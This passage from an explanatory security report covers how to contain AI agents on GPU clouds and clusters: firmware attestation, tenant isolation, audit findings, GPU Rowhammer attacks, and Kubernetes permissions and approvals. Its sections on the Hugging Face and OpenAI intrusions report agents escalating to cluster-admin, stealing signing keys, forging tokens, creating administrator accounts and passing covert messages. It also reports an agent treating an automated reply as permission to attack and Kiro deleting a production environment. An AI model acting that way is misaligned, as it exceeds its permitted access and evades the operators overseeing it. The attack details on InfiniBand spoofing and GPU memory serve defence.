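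*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by NIST as SP 800-193, sets out what should happen if the report shows a mismatch. It covers protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering quickly and securely. AMI, the maker of MegaRAC, summarises the resulting grades: a "protected" platform guards its firmware but may be unable to restore it fully, a "recoverable" one can detect corruption and repair it, and a "resilient" one meets all the guidelines for every critical device.

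In recovery, the root of trust typically restores damaged firmware from a protected copy. The guidelines' definition, as quoted by e4ds, limits recovery to firmware code and critical data. If an agent has copied a server's passwords, they will therefore still need changing after a full recovery.

### Nitro, Titan and Caliptra

The largest cloud providers build some of these defences into their own hardware. Eclypsium says that AWS's Nitro System isolates bare-metal servers with custom cards and that Google uses Titan chips as a hardware root of trust. Eclypsium is an outside vendor, and its brief descriptions do not establish which components each company measures or whether customers can check the results themselves.

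Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust. According to Lattice's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)*, the design covers secure boot and attestation, and leaves firmware updates, protection and recovery to other devices. Caliptra alone therefore provides much of the detection described in SP 800-193, but not the recovery. Lattice has an interest in pointing out this gap, since it sells chips that fill it and demonstrates one working with several Caliptra devices. The division of labour still seems sensible, because a root of trust with fewer tasks has less code that can go wrong.

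Caliptra's main advantage is that outside researchers can examine its open design, whereas customers of a proprietary system have to rely more on the company's claims. But an open design doesn't show how well a manufacturer has implemented it in a particular server. A customer of a smaller GPU cloud may have none of the three, and would benefit from asking how the provider cleans its BMCs and whether it will share attestation reports.

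### What a good report leaves open

Attestation proves what a machine loaded, but not that it was free of flaws. In February 2025, before AMI disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a server with an affected version of MegaRAC could have passed every check described here, because the firmware was genuine and its hash would have matched the operator's list. Anyone who knew of the flaw could still have bypassed the login.

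Measured boot also records the machine's state only at start-up. If an agent takes over a running program an hour later without changing any file measured at start-up, the register keeps its good value.

Attestation also doesn't check what an authorised user does. At Hugging Face, the agents reached cluster-admin with a valid credential that had far too many rights. Every node in those clusters could have passed attestation throughout the attack, because the agents didn't need to change the firmware to use the credential. Full attestation of a server therefore gives its operator good evidence about the server but none about an agent with administrator rights on it.

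### Has an AI agent altered firmware?

There seems to be no public case of an AI system changing firmware. The published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's July incident, ROME and Operation Snowball describe no such change. This is only moderately reassuring, since most security tools can't inspect firmware and an investigator who doesn't check it would miss any change.

AI can help with the work. Moore's team used language models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and the models used 38 billion tokens (units of text) in one month. Moore reports 123 confirmed flaws, 23 of them critical or high in severity. People directed the research, and most of the models' leads were wrong. Moore also compared eight models on one piece of BMC software, using a list of twelve possible weaknesses. All eight models identified the same six, but only one model identified each of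 the two hardest. An attacker or a defender would do better with several models than with one.

An attacker who finds a flaw in a BMC still has more to do to make a lasting change. The flaws Moore describes often led to administrator or root access on the BMC, but he calls getting from there into the firmware "tough", and getting from the firmware to the host harder still. An agent that already has root on a bare-metal server can skip some of these steps if the host channel is open and the BMC accepts unsigned firmware. Operators should therefore close that channel before letting agents run as root on physical servers, and rewrite the firmware before the machine goes to anyone else.

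## Separating customers on shared clusters

A provider that rewrites a server's firmware protects the next customer to rent it. But customers who use a cloud at the same time share networks, storage and sometimes management software, so they also need protection from each other. This is difficult on bare metal because the customer usually has root on the host, and an AI agent working for the customer may have it too. Anyone with root can give the host a false network identity, replace its drivers or switch off its firewall. The provider therefore has to enforce the separation somewhere the host can't change it, such as a network switch, a storage server or a card with its own processor.

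Nvidia's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, part of a design guide for GPU clouds, describes four physical networks in an AI data centre. One carries traffic to storage and the outside world, a second connects GPUs in different servers, a third connects GPUs within a rack, and the fourth is for management. The provider has to keep customers off the management network and divide each of the other three among customers.

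### The frontend network and the DPU

On the frontend network, a provider normally gives each customer a virtual private network. The equipment labels every packet with the customer it belongs to and delivers it only to that customer's machines. If the host applied the labels, an agent with root could change them. Nvidia therefore recommends doing this work on the DPU, the network card with its own processor. Nvidia describes the DPU as a hardware-based boundary between customers and the provider's infrastructure.

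The boundary holds only if the host can't control the DPU. According to Nvidia's *Modes of Operation*, its BlueField DPUs are "host-trusted" by default, which lets the host's administrator update the DPU's firmware. Unless the provider has blocked it, the administrator can also turn the DPU into an ordinary network card, which would presumably disable any firewall on it. In zero-trust mode, the provider can stop the host from updating the firmware or using the DPU's management link, and the host can't switch the mode off. But the provider chooses these restrictions one by one, so a customer who hears that a cloud uses "zero trust" still doesn't know which are active.

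Trusting the host is reasonable in a company's own data centre, where the people who run the servers and the network have the same employer. In a GPU cloud, Nanos and colleagues point out, the host's administrator is often the customer, whom the DPU is supposed to confine. They checked only a handful of providers and found at least one host with the management link still open. An agent with root on that host might have been able to change the rules separating it from other customers, though Nanos and colleagues don't report trying this.

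### InfiniBand partitions and management keys

The backend network in a GPU cluster often uses InfiniBand, a fast technology developed for supercomputers. It lets one server write directly into another's memory, including GPU memory. Oracle, which rents out bare-metal GPU clusters with root access, explains that InfiniBand was designed for a single trusted organisation. In Oracle's older, Ethernet-based clusters, a server can't use the backend network until a switch has authenticated it using a separate control network. InfiniBand has no such check. A central program called the subnet manager configures every switch and network card over the same network that customers use, so a customer with root access can try to send them instructions too.

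InfiniBand separates customers with partitions. Each packet carries a partition key, and a switch drops any packet whose key doesn't match the partitions assigned to that port. Every server also belongs to a default partition so that the subnet manager can reach it. Full members of a partition can communicate with every other member, while limited members can communicate only with full members. If the provider makes every customer's server a limited member of the default partition, each server can reach the manager but not other customers' servers. If the provider makes them all full members by mistake, customers' servers can reach each other through the default partition.

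Oracle enforces partitions both in the network card's firmware and in the switch. The card accepts only signed firmware, so a customer with root can't install a version that ignores the rules. The check in the switch is probably more valuable, because the switch is outside the customer's server.

These checks still depend on identifying each card correctly. The subnet manager identifies cards by a hardware number, and Oracle found that anyone with root on the host can change it. An agent could therefore give its card the number of a card in another customer's cluster. In response, Oracle records every card's number in the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of which card belongs at which switch port. If a number appears at the wrong port, the manager disables that port and leaves the genuine card connected.

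An agent might also impersonate the subnet manager. Management keys are meant to prevent this, since a device with a key ignores any change sent without the right one. Oracle says most operators use a single key for the whole network, so one leak exposes every device. Oracle gives each device its own key and changes the keys daily. It also locks the cards before handover so that the customer's host can't send the type of message the manager uses, and limits the rate of other requests so that a customer can't overwhelm the manager.

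Oracle is describing its own product and cites no outside test. The design is sound in principle because none of these controls relies on the customer's operating system, but it needs many settings to be right at once. Nvidia, which makes InfiniBand equipment, acknowledges that its security features "remain underutilized" and now offers preset profiles that turn on groups of them. The "Bare Metal Cloud" profile sets up partitions, while "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds the full set of management keys, a list of permitted hardware numbers, and limits on requests. Any provider that gives its customers root should use the second profile or build its equivalent.

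Nvidia also claims that partitions separate customers "cryptographically", which is misleading. Nvidia explains in its security guidelines that InfiniBand keys serve as access tokens and have no part in cryptographic operations. A partition key determines where a switch may send a packet but doesn't encrypt its contents. Customers worried about an intruder in the switches have to encrypt their own traffic.

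### Storage, GPUs and control planes

A customer with root on a node can ignore file permissions that the node's operating system enforces, so the storage servers have to verify independently which customer is connecting. Nvidia's guide calls for access controls on each storage volume, separate namespaces, and encryption for each customer. Encryption limits the damage if the access controls fail, as long as other customers can't get the keys.

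A provider can also split one GPU between several users. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole card. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides the card's processors and memory into separate hardware partitions, so users share less of the hardware. In some of the newest racks, GPUs in different servers can read and write each other's memory over a link called NVLink. A provider that divides such a rack between customers has to partition this link too, and Nvidia supplies software for this.

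GPU memory also has to be cleared. Earlier studies, reviewed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), recovered rendered images and AI model outputs from data left in it. Nvidia's *Workload Isolation* tells providers to wipe memory as well as disks between customers.

The same guidance recommends a separate Kubernetes control plane for each customer, and no more than one customer per worker node. Providers may run several customers' control planes in virtual machines on the same physical hardware. This is a sensible compromise. Someone who becomes cluster-admin on a shared control plane controls every customer's workloads, but someone who takes over a dedicated control plane still has to escape from a virtual machine to reach other customers. Nvidia considers bare metal the best isolation for a node but also the most expensive, and thinks virtual machines probably suit most customers.

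### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

SemiAnalysis, the firm for which Nanos and colleagues write, examined how well GPU clouds follow such advice. Between April and July 2026 it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers extensively and looked at many others more briefly. The work began as a check that software was up to date and grew into full security audits. The testers looked at networks, storage, containers, monitoring and management interfaces from the customer's side, and interviewed providers and their customers. They used only configuration mistakes and published flaws, some of which were more than three years old.

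SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells research and rates these same providers in a ranking called ClusterMAX. When a provider was slow to respond or hostile, SemiAnalysis told that provider's investors and its current and prospective customers about the problems. The tests are good evidence that these faults exist in commercial clouds, but they can't show how common each fault is, because SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many providers had it. It also doesn't name most of the providers. SemiAnalysis says that for every finding it either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself.

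On one InfiniBand network, the provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default one active. A single query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider. This test seems to date from November 2025, before the 2026 round, since Nanos and colleagues recount a dispute in April 2026 over a sentence about "visible endpoints" in an earlier article. The provider's marketing team had twice asked them to remove or soften it, saying that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025.

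The cluster where testers with four nodes could see 80 had a similar fault. Their nodes were full members of the default partition, a mistake that Oracle's limited membership is designed to prevent. The four nodes still couldn't reach each other in a standard connectivity test. The provider had also set no management key, which it blamed on the rush to hand over the machines. The provider's own login key gave root access to every host without a password, so anyone who stole it would have controlled the whole cluster.

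Another provider shared its monitoring system between customers. The testers' dashboard showed another customer's machine, and they found that the dashboard used a credential with access to every customer's logs and measurements. Customers were separated only by what the dashboard displayed. They included banks, telecommunications companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The exposed data included project names, GPU usage and the number of requests that AI models were handling. This exposure is much less serious than losing model weights, but it would help an attacker decide whom to attack and when.

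Outdated software was another weakness. At several providers, the testers escaped containers through a flaw in Nvidia's container software that had been public since 2025. One provider rated Bronze failed all four version checks, which covered CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming GPUs), Docker, the network cards' firmware, and a component that starts containers. Even Microsoft's Azure, rated Gold, had an outdated GPU driver in the environments tested, though it passed those four checks. Nanos and colleagues also list escapes from virtual machines among their results, but the escapes they describe in detail left the testers still inside a virtual machine.

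In the worst case, a provider had its customers share parts of one Kubernetes control plane, although the developers of the software it used advised against this. The testers could see the names of other customers' namespaces. Software across the cluster was more than two years out of date, the rules that should have blocked traffic between customers didn't work properly, and a management service on every node was reachable from the internet. The testers identified three possible ways to run code in another customer's account, built one of them in an afternoon, and demonstrated it on a second account that the provider had set up for them. The provider fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading, after several months of reminders.

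Another customer on that cluster sold access to open-weight AI models. The testers didn't attack it, but they point out that an intruder who controlled its servers could have read users' prompts and altered the models' answers. A coding agent that runs commands without asking its user might then have carried out whatever the altered answer told it to do. Poor separation at one cloud could therefore give an attacker control over agents on computers outside it.

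An AI agent with root on a rented server could exploit most of these faults. The testers wrote their demonstrations by hand or with help from open-weight models, because Anthropic's models refused outright and OpenAI's began to refuse after a while. An agent that had gone beyond its task would only need to check for known mistakes. Only a handful of the providers tested had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often.

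### Why laboratories rent whole clusters

A laboratory that rents a whole bare-metal cluster avoids many of these problems, because it shares its servers with no other customers and can run its own control plane. Nanos and colleagues say this is partly why frontier laboratories prefer such clusters. They add that the laboratories generally give the operator read-only access, so that a dishonest employee at the provider, or someone with a stolen password, can't change what the machines run. The provider with one root key for every host is an example of why a laboratory would want this limit.

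SemiAnalysis makes the claim about read-only access in a single sentence, without citing a source or naming a laboratory. The claim is plausible, because SemiAnalysis talks to many of the companies involved and Nvidia also observes that bare metal greatly reduces the operator's access. But it shouldn't be taken as a description of any particular contract.

A provider that can only monitor hosts can't install a kernel update, fix a bad permission or remove an intruder. The laboratory has to do this itself, quickly and on thousands of machines. If one of the laboratory's agents gained cluster-admin rights, the provider might notice unusual activity but couldn't log in to stop it. The provider could still cut the power or disconnect the network, since it controls the switches and management controllers, but it would have to be confident enough in its suspicions to interrupt a high-paying customer.

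Separation between customers also does nothing to protect a laboratory from its own agents, because the provider treats the agents, the researchers and the stored model weights as belonging to the same tenant. A laboratory could use the same tools internally by treating the machines that run its agents as an untrusted customer, with their own partition, storage and control plane, and with DPUs that don't trust the host. This would be less convenient, but it would be a much stronger boundary than a namespace in a shared cluster.

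### Attacks on GPU memory

Even a well-configured server can have a weakness in its memory chips. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row repeatedly and very rapidly, which can drain charge from the neighbouring row until some of that row's bits flip. The attacker never writes to the neighbouring row and doesn't need permission to use it.

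Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on the RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card that some cloud providers rent out. According to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, it cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by corrupting the model's weights.

Researchers soon showed that attackers could do much more than spoil a model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. This gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory, and the researchers used it to take secret encryption keys and a language model's weights. They then gained root access to the host by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusted.

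Their attack worked even when the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) was on, which limits the card's access to the computer's memory. Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also led to control of the host, but they needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting according to the report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped all four of these attacks. With ECC on, the card stores a few extra bits with each 16 bytes of data, which let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like one, and the card then "repairs" the wrong bit and continues with bad data. The earlier attacks produced so few flips that two or three in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely.

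GPUThor changed this by producing far more bit flips. The table gives the number of flips on the same model of card with ECC off.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | What the attacker gained | Protection that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage to another user's AI model | ECC |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | All GPU memory, then root on the host | ECC |
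| GDDRHammer | 758 | Root on the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | None for a rare type of error; IOMMU for a commoner type |

On an A6000, GPUThor causes about 7,200 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. The GPUThor paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times compares GPUThor's result on the most vulnerable card, an RTX A5000, with GPUHammer's result on the A6000.

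With ECC on, Lin, Qu and colleagues attacked four banks of an A6000's memory. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers could cause roughly one an hour, enough to badly disrupt a shared server. They used the missed error to gain root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They could also use 26 of the detected errors to gain root in the few milliseconds before the GPU stopped, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the final stage of the attack took less than two minutes.

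An attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, which any agent doing machine-learning research has. On a vulnerable card, an agent running code in a sandbox could therefore gain root access to the physical host without finding a flaw in the container or the kernel. University researchers developed these attacks, and there seems to be no public case of an AI agent using one.

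The danger to large training clusters is much smaller at present. GPUThor reports no bit flips on the GPUs it tested with HBM, the type of memory in Nvidia's main data-centre products, or on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. Such cards may still be vulnerable, because the attack was tuned to one generation of hardware. The risk is greatest on workstation cards in cheaper clouds. GPUBreach found two providers that rented such cards with ECC off by default, probably because ECC slows some programs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory.

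Nvidia had recommended ECC as the main defence. After GPUThor, it advised providers to combine ECC with the IOMMU, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among scientists. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. Providers should also monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and reconsider which users share a GPU. Monitoring should help because the search for usable errors took days, but the GPUThor team warns that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections.

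### What confidential computing protects

Every measure so far requires customers to trust the provider. Confidential computing is for customers who don't want to rely on that trust. In a typical design, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. The GPU exchanges data with that virtual machine over an encrypted connection and blocks other parts of the computer from reading the GPU's memory. Before sending any secrets, the customer checks signed attestation reports from the processor and the GPU. If everything works, a laboratory can run a model on rented hardware without letting the provider's staff read its weights.

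Confidential computing is fairly new on GPUs. In a 2024 post quoted by Eclypsium, OpenAI wrote that early versions were "just hitting the market" and that nobody should expect them to be flawless. The GPUThor paper mentions later research in which data leaked from the connection between processor and GPU in a confidential-computing setting. Confidential computing normally protects a virtual machine, so a bare-metal customer would have to run its own hypervisor to use it.

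Confidential computing uses encryption to keep outsiders from reading the data in a protected virtual machine, but it doesn't confine an AI agent running inside. The agent sees the same unencrypted data as any other program there. If the agent has root access and the model's weights are in memory, it can read them. It can also send them out if the network allows it. Attestation doesn't help, because it doesn't check what an authorised program does.

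Confidential computing can make a misbehaving agent harder to catch. On an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can inspect the memory from outside to see which programs are running, without relying on tools that an agent with root might have disabled. Confidential computing blocks this inspection by design. The operator can still pause or delete the machine and measure its outgoing traffic and power use, but can't easily distinguish a training run from an unauthorised copy of a model.

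A laboratory can recover part of this view by including monitoring software in the virtual machine. Attestation then confirms that the monitor was there at startup, but not that an agent with root access has left it running. It would be safer to put the agent in one protected virtual machine, and the monitor and network filter in another that the agent can't administer. The provider still couldn't read the laboratory's secrets, and the agent would have to get through a second barrier to hide what it was doing.

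## Identities, permissions and approvals

An agent can't switch off a monitor in another virtual machine if the agent's account isn't allowed to administer that machine. Permissions like this cost much less than separate hardware. Unlike a hypervisor, which fails when somebody finds a flaw in it, a permission often fails because an administrator granted too much access and nobody noticed. At Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents gained their widest access with a valid credential.

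### One request through a cluster

When an agent asks a Kubernetes cluster to start a training job, the cluster's central server first authenticates the sender. The agent presents a signed token or a certificate, and the server refuses the request if the signature is wrong or the credential has expired. Anyone who steals a valid token can also pass this check.

The next stage is authorisation. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator writes roles that list permitted actions on particular types of resource, such as creating pods or reading stored passwords, and assigns them to accounts. The server refuses anything that no role permits. Kubernetes roles can only grant rights, so to take one away, an administrator has to find every role that includes it. Members of one built-in group, system:masters, skip this check and can do anything in the cluster.

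Admission policy then checks the contents of the request. RBAC can determine whether the agent may create a pod, while admission policy can also check which software the pod will run, how many GPUs it requests and whether it would have access to the host's files. The policy can reject or alter the request, but it applies only to requests that make changes. A request to read a stored password never reaches this stage, so only authentication and authorisation can stop it.

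If the request passes, a scheduler picks a node and the node starts the container. The node can still refuse, for example if it has too little memory or can't obtain the software image. The server can also write an audit record at each stage, including for requests it refuses. The record doesn't block anything, but it may be the only evidence of which account made the request. If 50 programs share one account, the record doesn't show which of them was responsible.

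### When creating workloads amounts to root

An agent that runs experiments probably needs permission to create pods. Whoever creates a pod also chooses its settings, so in a cluster that accepts privileged pods, this permission can amount to root access on any node where the scheduler will place one.

Kubernetes includes an admission check with three levels. The loosest allows everything, the middle one blocks known ways to gain privileges on the host, and the strictest also stops containers from running as root. An administrator has to turn the check on, because a new namespace accepts everything by default.

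According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which analyses Hugging Face's timeline, a storage driver (a program that attaches disks to pods) had a role that let it create pods anywhere in the company's cluster, and no admission policy rejected privileged pods. The agents used the cluster's own token service to issue themselves tokens for the driver's account.

A stricter admission policy might not have prevented the first escape to a host. OpenAI describes an agent entering a privileged workload, and if that workload already existed, the agent didn't have to create anything the policy could block. But a stricter policy should have stopped the privileged pod that an agent created in another cluster early the next morning. Storage drivers often need privileged pods, so administrators usually exempt these drivers from the policy. They then have to make sure that nobody else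 can create pods under the exemption.

Narrow permissions did block some of the agents' requests elsewhere in the intrusion. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a node's temporary credentials and could read information about that node and its pod, but OpenAI reports that the cluster blocked its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. AuthMind, a security vendor, reports that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations on a credential store and that the role's policy blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. Delinea adds that the agents sent their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without performing it. The denials are good evidence that the policy worked, but the agents' choices about what to attempt also limited the damage.

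### An identity for each program

A workload identity is an account for one program. Kubernetes can give each pod its own token. The token typically expires after about an hour unless the software renews it, and it stops working when the pod is deleted, so a copied token soon becomes useless. The audit record also shows which workload used the token.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI doesn't change the remedy, which is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts. This is mostly right. Delinea reports that the agents logged in to an internal Hugging Face database with a non-expiring password they had read from a worker many hours earlier. A one-hour token copied at the same time would have expired by then. But short lifetimes probably help less against agents than against people, because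 agents work quickly. The agents at Hugging Face took 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative access on several clusters, and the tokens they issued to themselves lasted 24 hours. A short lifetime mainly limits how long an agent can keep its access, and gives the operator regular chances to refuse a renewal.

The security of short-lived tokens also depends on the key that signs them. Agents stole signing keys at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the OpenAI key gave later agents administrator access on 19 July. According to Delinea, investigators saw the forged tokens at Hugging Face used only to read the agents' own private datasets, and Hugging Face replaced the key. Delinea recommends keeping signing keys in a separate service that signs tokens on request, so that ordinary workloads cannot read them.

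The operator of an AI agent also has to decide whose access rights it should use. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses. The team found several agents that held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network, so anyone who could chat with such an agent could use that person's access. NVIDIA advises operators to match an agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it. On a cluster, it would be safer to give the agent its own identity and only those of the user's rights that the task requires. An agent that uses an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, and the records don't distinguish its actions from the engineer's.

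An agent can leak any credential it can read. Even where NVIDIA's testers couldn't send data out over the network, they persuaded agents to print secrets in the chat. The testers therefore recommend a token broker, a separate program that keeps the long-lived secrets and issues temporary tokens with limited permissions for each task.

### OpenAI's shared login

OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for the package server. It allowed them to write to the server from the start, so agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to start leaving each other messages there. In June, agents turned it into an administrator login. Because every workload depended on the same login, OpenAI couldn't revoke it for one misbehaving agent without cutting off the others.

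On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. This closed the June route to administrator rights, but the agents were soon using the rebuilt server again. On 9 July they obtained anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, and anonymous access makes it even harder than a shared login does to work out who did what. The agents later tried to turn these tokens into administrator rights but failed.

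After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, then removed the package server from the research container service. It did not announce a separate login for each workload in its August report. Separate logins would have shown which agents were writing messages and let OpenAI limit most agents to downloading packages, but they would not have fixed the server's flaws, which gave agents other ways in.

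### Hugging Face's shared connector

Hugging Face linked its clusters through a connector program that used one credential for all of them. The connector's account belonged to the system:masters group, so the authorisation stage refused none of its requests. The company admits in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted by Delinea, that one stolen credential "was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The agents gained cluster-admin access to two clusters within a second, and reached most of the others that trusted the same account. A single request to the connector also gave them a list of every cluster it served.

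Hugging Face made the problem worse by storing the credential in one production object with 135 other keys, including the key to the company's internal network. Anyone with permission to read that object could read all 136.

The agents in the attack needed software flaws to get in. Delinea, which sells identity security, is right that they never had to defeat a login check after that, and better permissions would have blocked several of the later steps. But Delinea also claims that ten of the twelve steps were simply reads of credentials, while its own step-by-step list labels only four as reads.

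Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, begun a wider replacement of secrets and tightened admission controls on its clusters. According to Delinea, it also stopped pods from reading their host's cloud credentials, which was one of the ways the agents had gained greater privileges. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face did not say whether each cluster would get its own connector credential. A new credential with the same reach as the old one would be just as dangerous if stolen. Giving each cluster its own credential would limit a thief to one cluster, and narrowing the credential's role would limit them to part of that cluster.

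### An agent that restarts failed nodes

Suppose a company with a 200-node cluster wants an agent to restart failed nodes in one group of 40 between 22:00 and 06:00, when few engineers are awake. The quickest solution is to give the agent the cluster-admin role, which lets it start a privileged pod on a node and restart the machine from there.

A limited role takes more work. Kubernetes roles can name actions and individual nodes, but not hours, and Kubernetes has no built-in action for restarting a physical machine. The company therefore puts a small restart service between the agent and the machines. The service keeps the credential that controls the power, and the agent can ask it only to restart a particular node. Before acting, the service checks that:

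- the node is one of the 40
- the time is between 22:00 and 06:00
- a separate health monitor has marked the node as failed
- the agent has made fewer than two restarts in the past hour.

| What a hijacked or mistaken agent could do | As cluster-admin | With the restart role |
|---|---|---|
| Restart machines | Any of the 200, at any hour | Failed nodes among the 40, at most 16 a night |
| Stop jobs | Every job in the cluster | Only jobs still running on a failed node |
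| Read stored passwords and keys | All of them | None |
| Get root on a host | Yes, through a privileged pod | Only by finding a flaw in the service or the cluster |
| Keep its access after 06:00 | Yes, by creating another administrator account | No, because its token expires and it can't create accounts |
| Weaken the controls | Change roles and admission policy | Nothing, as long as it can't alter the service or the monitor |

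The health monitor is essential because it keeps the agent from deciding for itself which nodes have failed. Suppose the agent could make that decision, and one training job used all 40 nodes and saved its progress after each hour of running. If the agent restarted one node every 30 minutes, the job would keep going back to its last save before it could reach the next. In eight hours the company would lose 2,560 GPU-hours (40 nodes × 8 GPUs × 8 hours), even though the agent had stayed within its limits on nodes, hours and restarts. A limited role therefore needs an independent check on the reason for an action as well as a list of permitted actions.

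The company has to write and maintain the service, and some failed nodes will stay down until morning because a restart doesn't fix them. For most companies, keeping an agent away from every password in the cluster is probably worth these drawbacks.

### Temporary elevation and emergency access

If a restart fails, the agent could ask for temporary elevation, which grants extra rights for one task and expires automatically. For example, it might receive root on one node for 30 minutes, after the cluster has moved all other work off that node. This is much safer than permanent root access, but the agent could still change the node's firmware in that time.

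Two-person approval requires someone other than the requester to agree before such access begins. Kubernetes can't enforce this itself, so companies usually do it in the system that issues credentials or in the repository that stores the cluster's configuration. Two agents should not count as two people, particularly if they run on the same model, because one hidden instruction might mislead both.

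The approval should also go straight to the system that enforces it. In the AI Security Institute's supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack. If the credential system requires a signed approval from a named person, the agent can't get credentials by misreading a message.

Companies also need emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, for times when the approval system is broken. They typically lock away a powerful credential, alert several people when anyone uses it, and replace it afterwards. An agent should not be able to get this credential. Engineers will be most tempted to hand it over during an outage, when they have the least time to check what the agent is doing.

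### How large clouds restrict their own staff

A cloud provider's engineers could expose thousands of customers, so the largest providers limit what their staff can do. Amazon says its employees cannot log in to the host on its Nitro servers or read a customer's memory, and that they maintain the machines through a restricted set of logged commands. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

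Microsoft's Customer Lockbox instead lets a customer approve or reject a support engineer's request to access the customer's data, and Google's Access Approval works in a similar way. Both have exceptions, including some emergencies and legal demands. Amazon's approach is stronger in principle because there is no login to steal or misuse, but it is harder to build because engineers must be able to repair a machine without looking inside it. A smaller provider that keeps one root key for all its hosts has neither protection.

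### The Kiro outage

Limits on access to customers' machines don't protect a provider's own services. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had at least two outages after its engineers let AI coding tools make changes. According to an anonymous source cited by TechTarget, one tool, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours, and that the tools had an operator's permissions and didn't need a second person's review.

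Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the December 2025 event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and called the claim of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

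Amazon's account of the cause is compatible with most of the Financial Times' report. If Kiro deleted the environment, it could do so only because someone had given it a role that allowed it. Amazon is right that any tool or person could misuse such a role. But the choice to delete matters, because an experienced engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro was involved. It says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the report that nobody had to review the change.

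Anonymous employees and Amazon, which has a reputation to protect, disagree about the number of outages. Even Amazon's account shows that an agent can interrupt a service during ordinary work, without an attacker or an escape by the agent. The case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Agents that nobody switches off

Agents can also keep their access long after anyone needs it. The security company Arrakis examined thousands of AI agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180. Arrakis also found that 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configuration.

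About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned request from outside the company. Someone who found the right web address might be able to start an agent and use whatever access it still had. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says nobody removes these agents because "in most companies nobody owns it".

Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers aren't a random sample of companies. Some of the agents may run only once a quarter, so the 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect than the 60-day one. Most seem to be business tools connected to services such as cloud storage and marketing platforms, and the sample doesn't show how many can control a cluster. Still, operators can easily deal with neglected agents by giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, and removing its credentials if the owner doesn't renew them.

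### Human approval

Human approval works best when requests are rare and easy to understand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 147 hours, or 18 working days. Requiring human approval for every action would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

Reviewers also get tired. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row is likely to approve the next one without reading it, and an engineer annoyed by the prompts may turn them off. Kiro's default of asking before every action may therefore be less safe in practice than it seems.

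Even an attentive reviewer can approve a dangerous action if it looks routine. NVIDIA's testers got agents to install a software package that ran the testers' own code during installation. Coding agents often install packages, so a reviewer who sees only the command may have no reason to object. It makes more sense to ask for approval when an agent requests new permissions or is about to do something it can't undo, and to show the reviewer what the action would change. In the restart example, the agent would need approval for root access on a node but not for routine restarts.

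### Review by another model

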